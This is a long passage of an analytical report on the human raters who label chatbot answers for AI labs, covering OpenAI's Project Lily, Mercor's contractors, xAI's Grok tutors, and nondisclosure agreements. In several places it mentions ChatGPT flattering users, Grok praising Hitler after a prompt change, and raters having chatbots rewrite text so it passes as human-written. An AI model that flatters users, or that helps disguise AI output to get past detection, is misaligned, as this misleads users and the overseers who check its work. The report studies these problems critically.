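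The raters don't see usernames. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see, above the prompt, a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. OpenAI filters the conversations to remove personal details but acknowledges that the filter can miss some. The summary is bad for privacy, but it helps raters judge whether a response is flattery. "Go for it" may be fair advice to someone who has run restaurants for 20 years and wants to open a café, but reckless for someone deep in debt.

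A rater who looks for sycophancy is mostly applying OpenAI's own standard, so a reviewer who corrects the rater may be passing on what the lab wants. But raters may replace that standard with one that is easier to predict. Suppose ChatGPT agrees with the user in 100 conversations, where the user is right in 70 and the other 30 replies are flattery. A rater who has seen reviewers object to flattery might mark down all 100 replies to be safe. This would catch every case of flattery, but it would also teach the model to withhold agreement when users are right. Nobody has shown that raters on Project Lily do this. OpenAI could check by including conversations where the user is plainly correct and counting how often raters object to the agreement.

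### Reviewers who may not explain their suspicions

404 Media's second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), covers a wider group of OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand contractors. It quotes a document for contractors who review other contractors' work. The document bans GPTZero and all other AI detectors as unreliable, and reviewers may not use AI to write their feedback, even Grammarly or a translation program. Its rules for handling a suspected rater include "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", the second on the grounds that people who know the signs can hide them more easily. It is unclear whether OpenAI or a vendor wrote these rules, so a rater who objects to them may not know which company is responsible.

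The signs include repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many em dashes, and finishing the work very quickly. None of them proves much on its own, as an invented example shows. Suppose chatbots write 10% of raters' comments, and each of three signs appears in 60% of those comments but in only 15% of the ones people write. After one sign, the chance that a chatbot wrote the comment is still only 31%. If the signs are independent, the chance after all three is

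$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6^3}{0.1 \times 0.6^3 + 0.9 \times 0.15^3} \approx 0.88$$

The advice to look at the overall pattern is therefore sound if the signs are independent, but they may not be. A former magazine editor may write fluently, use plenty of em dashes and finish early, all because of the same professional experience. If the signs cluster as much in honest people's work as in chatbots', the second and third signs add no evidence, and the reviewer should still be only 31% sure. Mercor recruits professional writers, so its reviewers probably meet many such people.

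There is also a good case for secrecy. If raters who use chatbots learned the three signs and removed them until each appeared in only 15% of their comments, a comment with all three would be no more suspicious than any other. People do adapt this way. A retail expert told the journalist Josh Dzieza about asking one chatbot for help with a task, then asking another to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human.

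But an honest rater whom a reviewer wrongly suspects has no way to answer the charge. One contractor, who admitted using AI, showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, in which their employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. An honest rater would learn very little from the same letter. If their em dashes had raised the suspicion, they wouldn't know to explain that they had used them for 30 years, or to stop using them before they lost the next job too.

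Honest raters may also try to make their work look human by adding a typo, leaving an easy item open for a few extra minutes, or cutting a careful explanation down to a rough one. This is an inference, since neither the documents nor the contractors describe it. These changes affect the writing and timing, so they wouldn't necessarily change which answer a rater picks. On the ibuprofen question, the rater could still enter A but write "A seems safer" instead of three tidy sentences about the drug's effect on blood pressure. OpenAI would then get the right label but lose the explanation, one of the two things it pays for on Project Lily.

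Reviewers can't easily learn from their mistakes either. A contractor told Cox that many people in related Slack channels post an example and ask "Is this AI?", and that colleagues usually say yes. But those colleagues don't know who wrote the text. They may be right, since people presumably post only the most suspicious examples, or they may be teaching one another the same error.

Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. The company said it removes people from a project at once when it can "confirm" that they used AI for a task. This is consistent with a ban on reviewers using detectors, because Mercor may have better evidence than the reviewers do, such as a record of what was on the rater's screen. Mistakes should be rare if "confirm" means finding a log of the rater pasting text into a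 chatbot, but they could be as common as the mistaken bans at Scale if it means that a second person shared the first one's impression.

A vendor could keep secret the signs its reviewers look for and still let raters defend their work. It could tell a rater which item is in question and ask them to explain their choice on a short call, or to rate a similar item while someone watches. Someone who read both answers can usually say what was wrong with the one they rejected. The vendor could also measure its reviewers' accuracy by having some raters write 200 comments under supervision, generating another 200 with a chatbot, and mixing them all into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers flagged 20 of the supervised comments, the vendor would know that they wrongly flag about one honest comment in ten.

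### What workers report about Mercor

The most detailed account of working for Mercor comes from *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers from several companies, and most asked for a pseudonym because they feared retaliation. People with a grievance may be more likely to talk to a reporter, so their accounts are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

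A former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya took a job at Mercor after an AI interviewed her. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Hundreds of people on her project were writing questions, ideal answers and checklists for grading answers. Managers called the customer "the client" and didn't say what the project was for. She enjoyed the work, and the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later.

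Her next project was to evaluate what seemed to be real people's conversations with chatbots. She received the offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. There wasn't enough work for everyone, and when new tasks arrived, she said, everyone "would drop what they were doing and jump on them like piranhas". A third project closely resembled the first, except that she also had to find questions the model couldn't answer, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that demands grew, deadlines tightened and pay fell as projects went on.

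Mercor also cut pay for about 5,000 people who tagged Instagram videos for Meta. It ended their project, which paid $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job under a new name for $16. The new project's Slack had no help channel or team leads, and workers could no longer send each other private messages. Raters who were unsure how to tag a video could only ask in the main channel, where many others were confused too.

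The monitoring software, Insightful, tracked working time to the second, and Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Workers who stopped typing for a few minutes got a message asking whether they had been working, though a rater comparing two long answers may spend that long reading. Chris, a television writer, said colleagues sometimes posted that they had exceeded the target time on a hard task and were gone the next day. He began switching the software off while he read the instructions, and worked unpaid whenever he exceeded the target time.

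If many raters underreport their hours, Mercor's own figures will understate how long tasks take. Suppose a task takes five hours and the target is four. Raters who hide the fifth hour appear to finish on time, and anyone who records it looks slow by comparison. A manager looking at the dashboard therefore has no reason to think the target is too short and may even cut it to three and a half. The lab, if it sees the figures at all, will also underestimate how long careful work takes.

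Finishing very quickly is also risky, because it is one of the signs of AI use. A pharmacist might recognize the mistake in the long ibuprofen answer within 30 seconds. If reviewers on that project look for the same signs, the pharmacist would be wise to wait before submitting the label, though nobody can tell them how long.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza this is contract work that can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. Plaintiffs in three class-action lawsuits filed in the six months before the feature appeared argue that Mercor controls its workers so closely that it should treat them as employees.

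The labs cause some of the disruption. People across the industry told Dzieza that a lab typically orders a batch of data, then pauses the job while it finds out how the data affect its model. It may come back with different requirements. If the new tasks take longer, the vendor's price estimate is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or hurries people. A senior employee at a major data company said that labs keep vendors in the dark and vendors "inevitably keep the contributors in the dark". A lab that revises its instructions after agreeing on a price can therefore cause a pay cut without knowing it.

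### What a reviewer's approval is worth on a short project

Short projects change how much a rater loses when a reviewer rejects a label. In the earlier removal example, a rater who valued honesty at $5 faced a 2% risk of removal for each failed label. Suppose the same rater now earns $1,000 a week. If the project has a 5% chance of ending each week, the rater can expect 19 more weeks of work, but if the chance is 50%, only one. The threshold in the last column is how likely the honest label must be to pass review before it pays to enter it:

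| Situation | Income at risk | Cost of a failed label | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long project | $19,000 | $385 | 0.49 |
| Short project | $1,000 | $25 | 0.40 |
| Short project, and removal also costs $10,000 of later work | $11,000 | $225 | 0.49 |

A rater who thinks the honest label has a 45% chance of passing would enter it on the short project but not on the long one. Someone who expects the job to end next week has little reason to please a reviewer, so unstable work could make ratings more honest. This holds only if being removed doesn't affect the rater's later jobs.

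What workers believe about the consequences of removal matters as much as Mercor's actual policy. The company says it removes people from "the project". When a project ends, its managers often post links to others and encourage workers to apply, but thousands of people do. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. A rater in her position may well assume that a bad record would end their chances of getting more work, whether or not anyone looks at it.

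Many of them would find the income hard to replace. Mercor has advertised work for writers at $75 to $150 an hour, according to Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, and contractors in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) call the pay excellent. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter recounts learning about Mercor in a Facebook group full of unemployed writers, some of whom were asking where to find a food bank.

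In a Longreads (2026) excerpt, the same screenwriter describes being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. The dismissals were always abrupt and could come while the writer was waiting on Zoom to discuss a task with a reviewer. Mercor said it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

Raters who change projects this often have little time to learn what any one reviewer likes, which should leave more room for their own judgment. But they also have little time to learn what the lab means by its guidelines. They may fall back on whatever passed review on the last project, so one client's preference for long answers could show up in another client's data.

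### When a chatbot does the rating

One contractor told Cox that they see AI use "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Two of the three OpenAI contractors he interviewed said people had lost their jobs over it, and employees of data companies told Dzieza they were constantly battling it. A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose. None of these accounts gives a percentage. The number of people a vendor catches depends on how hard it looks and leaves out those who hide their AI use best.

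Better figures exist for an older kind of work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the MTurk workers who summarized research abstracts for the study had used a language model. A follow-up that year put the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about using one. Asking them not to, and making it harder, cut that share by about half. Those workers were paid small sums, and ChatGPT was new. Mercor's contractors earn far more and know they could lose the work for using a chatbot, but they also have much better chatbots. The old figures show that the temptation is strong, but they can't be applied to preference comparisons in 2026.

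Shorter deadlines seem to encourage contractors to use chatbots. The retail expert turned to them after Mercor cut the target time for a task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. The contractor with the termination letter said they had "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work.

When a rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and enters its choice, the lab receives a model's guess at the right answer, recorded as a person's judgment. On a factual question the guess may be good. Suppose 80 of 100 careful raters would choose A on the ibuprofen item. If 30 of them, with the same mix of opinions as the rest, instead enter the choice of a chatbot that picks A because of the drug interaction, A's share rises to 86%.

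Raters who ask a chatbot also distort the data on questions of taste. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A, and again 30 of them ask a chatbot and submit its answer. If it picks A, the lab sees 72 votes for A and thinks opinion is less divided than it is. If it picks B, A gets only 42 votes and loses. In the first case, the agreement rate between two random raters also rises from 52% to about 60%, so the vendor's dashboard shows an improvement.

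Test questions won't reliably catch raters who use chatbots. Good test questions have a nearly certain answer, which a capable chatbot is likely to get right. Repeating items won't help much either if the chatbot gives the same rating twice. A rater who uses a chatbot could easily outscore a tired colleague who reads everything.

On a project like Lily, the damage could be worse, because the rater may consult the same model that OpenAI is trying to correct. If ChatGPT tends to score warm praise highly, it will also give high scores to the flattery that raters are supposed to remove. Cox mentions model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on AI-written text, but that applies most directly to the critiques and example answers that contractors write. With preference labels, the reward model would learn the chatbot's scoring preferences, and the next chatbot would then be trained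 to match them.

Some labs may not object in principle to ratings produced by chatbots, since they already use models to grade answers. But a lab can get those ratings directly for a tiny fraction of what it pays a professional, and it would then know their source. When ratings from people and chatbots are mixed without being marked, the lab can't give either the right weight.

Instead of checking punctuation, OpenAI could look for these raters by having several popular chatbots judge 50 items on which people are divided, then comparing the chatbots' verdicts with each rater's. If an honest rater typically matches a given chatbot on about 30 of the 50, one who matches it on 48 is very unlikely to have done so by chance. Such a rater might simply share the chatbot's taste, so OpenAI should talk to the rater rather than dismiss them over the result. If raters learned that matching a chatbot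 could get them fired, they would have a reason to choose the answer the chatbot didn't.

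## xAI's in-house raters: the same work without a vendor

A Mercor contractor who dislikes a rule may not know whether Mercor or OpenAI wrote it. Raters at xAI mostly haven't had this problem, because the company hired many of them itself. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, develops the chatbot Grok and calls its raters AI tutors. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) contrasts xAI's direct hiring with rivals' heavy reliance on contractors from outside firms.

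xAI is therefore a useful case for separating two explanations of why ratings go wrong. If the trouble comes from the number of people between lab and rater, who lose or alter instructions and objections on the way, direct hiring should reduce it. If it comes from raters' dependence on an employer whose wishes they know, direct hiring could make it worse. Tutors know whose chatbot they are rating, and its owner often says in public how he wants it to answer.

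### What xAI told its tutors

Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, published in February 2025, draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. Five workers said new tutors had to read a document about the company's principles and how to spot bias. The document listed ten priorities for rating Grok's answers, including "be unbiased", "do not moralize, preach, or judge", and an instruction not to impersonate Musk unless a user asks.

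xAI also told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It defined wokeness as attention to important social issues, especially racial and social justice, and called it "a breeding ground for bias". Grok was supposed to avoid racism, Islamophobia, antisemitism and political or climate activism unless a user brought them up.

The document included sample answers from Grok, each with a verdict:

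| Question | Grok's answer | xAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What is the US government doing about the border crisis? | Listed measures such as more patrol agents and aid to Central America | Violation, because it left out the government's critics |
| Is it possible to be racist against white people? | Yes, but the effects may differ from those of racism against marginalized groups | Violation, because the answer should have stayed "a hard yes" |
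| What is your opinion of Disney's diversity quota? | Claimed to have no opinions, then said it could create "meaningful representation" | Violation, as an example of "manipulative tactics" |
| How do you define a Black person, and what about the "one-drop rule"? | Referred to African ancestry and criticized the rule as a tool of segregation | "A shining example" |

Some of these verdicts are easy to defend whatever one's politics, since an answer that denies having opinions and then gives one is misleading. But a conservative would be more likely than a liberal to object to each of the three answers marked as violations, and Business Insider describes no sample that xAI marked down for leaning right. The reporters may have picked the most striking samples, so the full document could be more balanced.

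Late in 2024, xAI started a project on "political neutrality". Tutors wrote questions to challenge Grok on subjects such as feminism and socialism, then adjusted its answers. They had to watch for creeping political correctness, such as Grok using the term LGBTQ+ unprompted, and teach it to be more open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories.

In another project, Aurora, tutors saw eight images for each prompt and picked at least two that matched it best. Many of the images showed Donald Trump, Kamala Harris or Musk, and four of xAI's ten example images were openly political. xAI told the tutors that the images were based on requests from users of Musk's social network X, so the political content may have come from those users.

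### How tutors read the company's wishes

Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to heavily favor right-wing beliefs. One said, "The general idea seems to be that we're training the MAGA version of ChatGPT," and thought xAI had designed the training process to filter out left-leaning tutors. Another, who had done similar work elsewhere, called it "very normal work" that only seemed special because of Musk. xAI did not respond to Business Insider's questions.

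The claim that xAI filtered tutors by their politics rests on one worker's impression. If it did, the remaining tutors could have rated every answer sincerely and still given xAI a narrow range of opinion. Vendors screen applicants too, but a lab that hires directly can choose raters for their outlook without having to explain to another company what it is looking for.

The document also left tutors with a lot to guess. xAI faulted the border answer for failing to give different viewpoints "equal value", but elsewhere it told tutors to reject answers claiming that both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not". A tutor rating an answer about climate policy or gender identity had to decide which instruction applied. Musk's public statements were an obvious guide. That February he said the next version of Grok would be more "based" (roughly, unafraid to offend) and would put truth above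 "political correctness".

### Following a written rule and guessing at an unwritten one

xAI has a good reply to some of this, although it didn't make it to Business Insider. A lab may decide how its own chatbot behaves, and tutors who apply its decisions are doing their job. Written standards are also common. CBS News describes developers writing detailed manuals of their preferred ethical stances, which human reviewers or AI systems then use to evaluate answers. Otto Kässi, a former Oxford researcher who has studied data annotation, told Business Insider that xAI's approach sets Grok apart from other chatbots and seems to have an audience.

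This reply applies to a tutor who marks down the answer about racism for weakening its "yes". xAI chose that rule and put it in writing, so the label accurately records what the company wanted, and anyone who thinks the rule is bad is objecting to xAI's policy. The reply doesn't apply to a tutor who marks down a fair summary of climate science because they suspect Musk would dislike it, since xAI never gave that instruction and may not want it.

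The border example offers a way to tell a tutor who applied the rule literally from one who guessed at the owner's politics. Grok's answer appears to describe the Biden administration's policies, and xAI objected that it ignored the government's critics. xAI was still using the document in early 2025, after Trump had taken office. Taken literally, the rule then required tutors to mark down answers that ignored critics of Trump's border policy too. A tutor who was guessing at the owner's politics might have let those answers through.

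xAI could measure this with pairs of answers that differ only in which party is in government. Suppose tutors see 100 answers that ignore a Democratic government's critics and 100 that ignore a Republican government's. All 200 break the rule. If tutors flag 90 of the first hundred and 50 of the second, the rule can't explain the gap of 40. Their own politics might. A comparable group of tutors could therefore rate the same answers without anyone at xAI being able to trace the labels to them. If their gap were only 10, most of the original gap would probably come from what tutors thought the company wanted.

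xAI can use labels from tutors who have studied its principles to check whether an answer follows those principles. The labels are a poor measure of whether the public finds Grok neutral, because the tutors have learned xAI's definition of neutrality.

### The tests and layoffs of September 2025

Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* describes how tutors had to compete for their jobs. From September 5, several senior people on the tutoring team, including its manager, lost access to Slack, the company's chat system. Some tutors then had to explain in one-on-one meetings what they did at the company. Diego Pasini, the new head of the team, asked workers to take tests that would determine their future roles. He gave them less than 24 hours to finish, and two people stayed up all night to do so.

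Some tests covered subjects such as coding and safety. For one called "Shitposters and Doomscrollers", workers had to rank posts on X from "Weak" to "Banger", identify spam, share their favorite memes and supply a screenshot of their own activity on the site. Former workers said they also had to rate disturbing memes, including one that showed a sexual assault.

Whether a post is spam can have a right answer, but how funny it is depends on who is judging. A tutor who wanted to stay had reason to guess the examiner's sense of humor, just as raters in the matching model guess the reviewer's view. The test is reasonable if xAI is hiring someone to write jokes in Grok's style. If the company wants people's honest reactions, the test has the same flaw as a vendor's agreement score, and tutors could lose their jobs over the result. The screenshot also let the employer see how tutors behaved on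 a site they may have used in their free time.

The first layoffs began on September 12, the day the tests were due. If 1,000 people took them and someone spent ten minutes on each person's answers, marking would have taken 21 people an eight-hour day. Software could have marked the coding questions, but probably not the answers about favorite memes. xAI may have marked the tests in a hurry or used other information to choose whom to keep.

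That night xAI emailed tutors to say it was cutting most of its generalists, who moved between projects, in favor of specialists. At least 500 people lost their jobs, which is consistent with the drop in the company's Slack membership that day from more than 1,500 to around 1,000. Workers lost access within 20 to 30 minutes of the notice, and some learned of the layoffs only when they couldn't log in. US workers were to be paid until their contract ended or November 30, whichever came first. That is up to 11 weeks' pay, far more than Mercor's contractors could expect when a project stopped.

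On September 15, Pasini told the remaining team at a meeting that they could "breathe a sigh of relief". Workers recalled being told there would be a 10% raise and no more cuts. A few hours later xAI let go of more than a hundred people, and by the next day Slack was down to about 900 members. Tutors at the meeting would have had little reason to believe other assurances, such as a promise that unpopular labels wouldn't count against them.

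When asked about the first layoffs, xAI pointed to its post on X saying it was hiring across many fields, according to Business Recorder's *Musk’s xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). It planned to expand its specialist team tenfold. It did not respond to Business Insider's questions about the later cuts.

Neither Business Insider article links a dismissal to a tutor's labels or to an objection to the political instructions. The layoffs were mostly by job category. But xAI closed many of its public Slack channels soon after the layoffs began, so the remaining tutors had fewer places to raise problems in front of colleagues.

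### The tutors' place within SpaceX

Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, and went public on June 12. *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports that xAI had more layoffs in early March and that the people in charge of the medical, legal, science and finance tutors left. In June, xAI paused hiring tutors because its recruiters couldn't keep up with applications. The pause was supposed to be temporary.

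That month Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service Starlink, replaced Pasini. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes the team as "hundreds of experts", so the tenfold expansion probably hadn't happened. SpaceX has also cut jobs elsewhere in its AI business. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that about 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video tool, in what is now called the SpaceX Super Intelligence group, lost their jobs within a week.

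With so much turnover, a tutor who had learned one manager's taste would soon have had to learn another's. Musk's opinions were easier to find and stayed relevant whoever ran the team, so they may have been a safer guide than any supervisor's.

*‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Musk told SpaceX employees in August 2026 that Grok would train on the "sum total" of the company's information. He said they would be its "parents" and it would inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs". An engineer's old email about a valve might be a more candid record of what they thought than a rating, because they wrote it to get the valve fixed. Now that employees know about the plan, they may write more carefully. Meta, which began recording its employees' clicks and keystrokes for AI training in April, said it wouldn't use the records in performance reviews. SpaceX hasn't explained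 in any detail what data it will collect or how it will handle them.

### Layers or dependence

Direct hiring solved one problem, since tutors received the political instructions from the company that wanted them. xAI hasn't disowned the document the way Anthropic disowned Surge's list. With fewer handoffs, instructions should also reach tutors more accurately.

Hiring tutors directly didn't stop them from guessing which answers the company wanted, and may have encouraged it. When the guidelines give no direction on a political question, a vendor's raters have no reason to consider the views of the client's owner if they don't know who the client is. But an xAI tutor who has seen Musk mock one of the two answers may choose the other to be safe.

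The evidence from xAI therefore slightly favors dependence as the reason raters enter the views they think are expected of them, while the number of layers better explains how instructions get distorted or invented before they reach raters. This evidence is thin, since it consists largely of what a few anonymous workers thought the company wanted, and none of them described changing a label to match. Musk is also far more outspoken than most owners, so direct hiring might have little of this effect at a lab whose executives keep their politics private.

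Grok's answers can't settle the matter. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) recounts a New York Times test that put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of the chatbot. By July 11, 2025, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Race and gender feature heavily in the tutors' instructions, so if their labels had been the main influence, one would not expect a leftward shift on social issues.

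The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political* reports that most of the changes came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before each conversation. When Grok praised Hitler that July, xAI blamed a few lines of instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. A lab that can change its chatbot's politics by editing a prompt doesn't need tutors to pretend to share those politics. It could put its chosen stance in the prompt and ask tutors for their honest reaction to the result.

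xAI is not a pure case of direct hiring either. Many of the people it cut in the second round appeared to work through outside agencies, and it has also had projects at Scale AI. This mixture could have produced better evidence than the interviews. xAI could have given the same items and guidelines to its own tutors and to a vendor's raters who didn't know the client. If layers are the problem, the vendor's raters should break more of the written rules. If dependence on a known employer is, xAI's tutors should lean further toward Musk's views on questions the rules don't cover. xAI would also need untraceable ratings from both groups, in case its tutors simply agreed with him more.

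## Nondisclosure agreements and what a rater may report

xAI's tutors could take a complaint about an instruction to the company that wrote it. Raters at vendors often can't, partly because they have signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep certain information secret. AFP calls these agreements a common practice in the industry and spoke to a worker who couldn't even name her former employer.

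### What raters agree to keep secret

Freelancers who work for Claru AI (a trade name of the California company Reka AI) accept its *Annotator Master Services Agreement* by clicking a button. The agreement treats everything a rater sees on the platform as confidential, including "client information, annotation guidelines, training materials, quality standards". Pay seems to be confidential too, because the agreement counts compensation terms among a project's details, which are confidential. The duty of confidentiality lasts for five years after the contract ends.

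Raters also agree not to identify or contact the client. Claru AI can immediately end the contract of a rater who does either, without a chance to remedy the breach, and the client can enforce this term directly. Claru AI can also ask a court to stop a rater from revealing secrets. If Claru AI ends the contract over a serious breach, it owes the rater nothing more. Raters may talk to a lawyer in confidence and disclose information if a court compels them to. The confidentiality terms contain no exception for reporting a problem to a regulator.

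Larger vendors have similar rules. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid raters to keep their own records of a project or share task instructions with any third party "or other contributors". Raters may discuss projects only in approved channels. Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* bar workers from naming clients or posting questions that others on their project have asked, but let them describe their work in general terms and review Mercor on sites such as Glassdoor.

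Mercor's *Terms of service* also forbid workers to negotiate pay with a client. For two years after leaving, they need Mercor's permission to work for any company it introduced them to, even indirectly. A rater who never learned the client's name can't easily tell which jobs this rules out.

### Why labs want secrecy

Labs have good reasons for some of this confidentiality. Raters on OpenAI's Project Lily read real people's conversations, and someone who asks a chatbot about an illness wouldn't expect a stranger to post the question online. Raters may also see a model months before its release, and its weaknesses would interest a competitor. HumanSignal's *Conduct & confidentiality*, a policy page for contractors, says its rules exist because AI companies' non-public data is involved.

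Tests lose their value if they leak. Suppose a lab has 1,000 secret test questions and its model can answer 60% of them. If 100 of the questions appear online and the model memorizes the answers during training, its score rises to 64%. The lab may think the model has become more capable when it has only memorized the leaked answers.

When a vendor takes screenshots to check that raters aren't leaking a task, it creates another copy of the task that could leak. Bindley (2026), in *USA*, reports at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor after a data breach that allegedly exposed screenshots of workers' computers.

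These reasons justify protecting users' conversations, unreleased models and test answers. They are weaker reasons to hide every rule in the guidelines from everyone outside a project, and even weaker reasons to stop raters from telling the lab about a mistake in its rules.

### How secrecy affects the labels

Suppose the guidelines tell raters to choose the "more complete" answer. Half the raters take this to mean the answer that covers every part of the question, and the other half take it to mean the longer one. On items where the two readings lead to different choices, two raters picked at random will agree only half the time. Two raters who discussed their choices would find the cause in a few minutes, but a vendor might attribute the disagreement to carelessness or taste.

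Keeping raters apart does give them less chance to copy one another's answers. A vendor could keep this benefit by letting raters discuss the rules at any time, but individual items only after everyone has submitted a label. Outlier's approved channels could serve this purpose if raters trusted them, but a rater who thinks a rule is foolish may not want to say so where the people who assign work can read it.

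Secrecy can do more harm when a rule produces bad labels and the lab doesn't know. A lab needs only one person to tell it. Suppose 200 raters use a bad rule and each has a 5% chance of noticing the problem. If a rater who notices has a 20% chance of telling the lab, the chance that the lab hears from at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.2)^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If a ban on contacting the client cuts the 20% to 1%, the lab's chance of finding out falls to about 10%, even though about ten raters would still notice the problem.

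NDAs also make it harder for raters to use their experience to find other work. A worker at the subcontractor Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity, "You can't give detail because of NDAs, which hurts resumes." A pharmacist at Mercor could write that they had rated medical answers, but couldn't name the lab or show an error they had caught. This gives their current vendor more power over them. In the earlier removal example, a rater who could lose $2,000 of future work needed a 44% chance of passing review for honest labeling to pay. If the rater could replace half of that income by showing past work to another vendor, the threshold would fall to 40%.

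Researchers who want to find out whether reviewers distort labels face the same obstacle, because they would need the guidelines, the raters' first labels and the reviewers' changes. A rater at Outlier would break the rules just by keeping copies of these. This is one reason so much of the public evidence about rating work comes from anonymous interviews and from files that vendors left publicly accessible by mistake.

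### What US raters reported in "Ghost Workers in the AI Machine"

The most detailed survey of US raters is "Ghost Workers in the AI Machine", which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and TechEquity published on September 30, 2025. They tested the questions on union members, then surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, took about ten minutes and didn't require any identifying information.

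The survey probably drew people with complaints. But the raters most afraid of breaking an NDA may not have responded, even anonymously, and their experiences may be among the worst. It's hard to know which bias is larger.

Half of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. Some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said a reviewer without it had marked down their answer. Managers often told workers in this position to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of making a proper appeal. If the expert was right, the client received a worse label and could not know that an expert had objected.

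More than 60% of the raters at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time allowed was too short, and a third did so every week. The tasks they skip for lack of time are presumably the long and difficult ones, so a lab may get the fewest careful labels on the tasks where it most needs them.

About 31% said that a vendor had suspended them, and most of these (88%) weren't paid during the suspension. Outlier suspended one worker for three months for allegedly breaking its community guidelines, and support replied with what looked like an automated template. The worker got the account back only after writing to a manager, who intervened. They concluded that software had flagged the account for no good reason. That may be right, but a worker who is never told the specific reason can't rule out a real breach.

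The study calls NDAs widespread but gives no figure for how many respondents had signed one. It is therefore stronger evidence that raters work with unclear standards and little explanation than that NDAs keep them quiet.

### Workers who would not talk

The clearest numbers on workers' refusal to talk come from other countries. Equidem, a labor rights group, interviewed 113 data labelers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* reports that 68 of the 110 people the researchers approached in Kenya declined to talk, as did 75 of 105 in Colombia.

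Local organizers blamed NDAs for the refusals. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, said workers came to the association "shaking, terrified by what they've signed". But people also turn down interviews when they are busy, distrust researchers or don't want to relive disturbing work, so the refusals don't prove that NDAs were the cause. The refusals also limit what anyone can conclude from the interviews. Even if all 42 Kenyans who agreed to talk had described the same problem, the share of the whole group who had experienced it could be anywhere from 38% to 100%.

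Kenyan workers also fear the platforms for reasons largely unrelated to NDAs. The Data Labelers Association had 800 members within a few months of its founding in early 2025, and Kanyugi said most kept their membership secret, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Joan Kinyua, the association's president, said in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that people who had worked for a month without pay had nobody to report it to. The association is considering legal action against Remotasks over wages that workers say they lost when the platform cut off their access in March 2024. Remotasks's parent company, Scale AI, says it paid for every completed task.

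Some workers may not be able to check what they promised. Rest of World's *Kenya* reports that Kauna Malgwi, a former moderator at Sama, asked the company for her personal data and received only part of the NDA she had signed. Someone in that position can't tell which disclosures are forbidden, so the safest choice is to say nothing.

### US labor law

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer generally can't use an NDA to stop them from discussing wages. But the law's definition of an employee excludes independent contractors and supervisors, and team leads with real authority over others could count as supervisors.

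Raters on GlobalLogic's payroll could therefore take their complaints to the labor board, while freelancers at Outlier or Mercor usually can't. About a fifth of the respondents to the "Ghost Workers" survey were independent contractors.

In deciding whether a rater is an employee, the labor board considers how the work is organized as well as what the contract calls the worker. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a proposed class action in which a Surge worker argues that the company's raters are employees. According to Clarkson Law Firm's *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*, a statement by the worker's lawyers, raters have little or no control over their projects, pay, deadlines or choice of client. The suit relies on California's wage rules, which use a different test, so a win wouldn't automatically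 give raters the federal right to organize.

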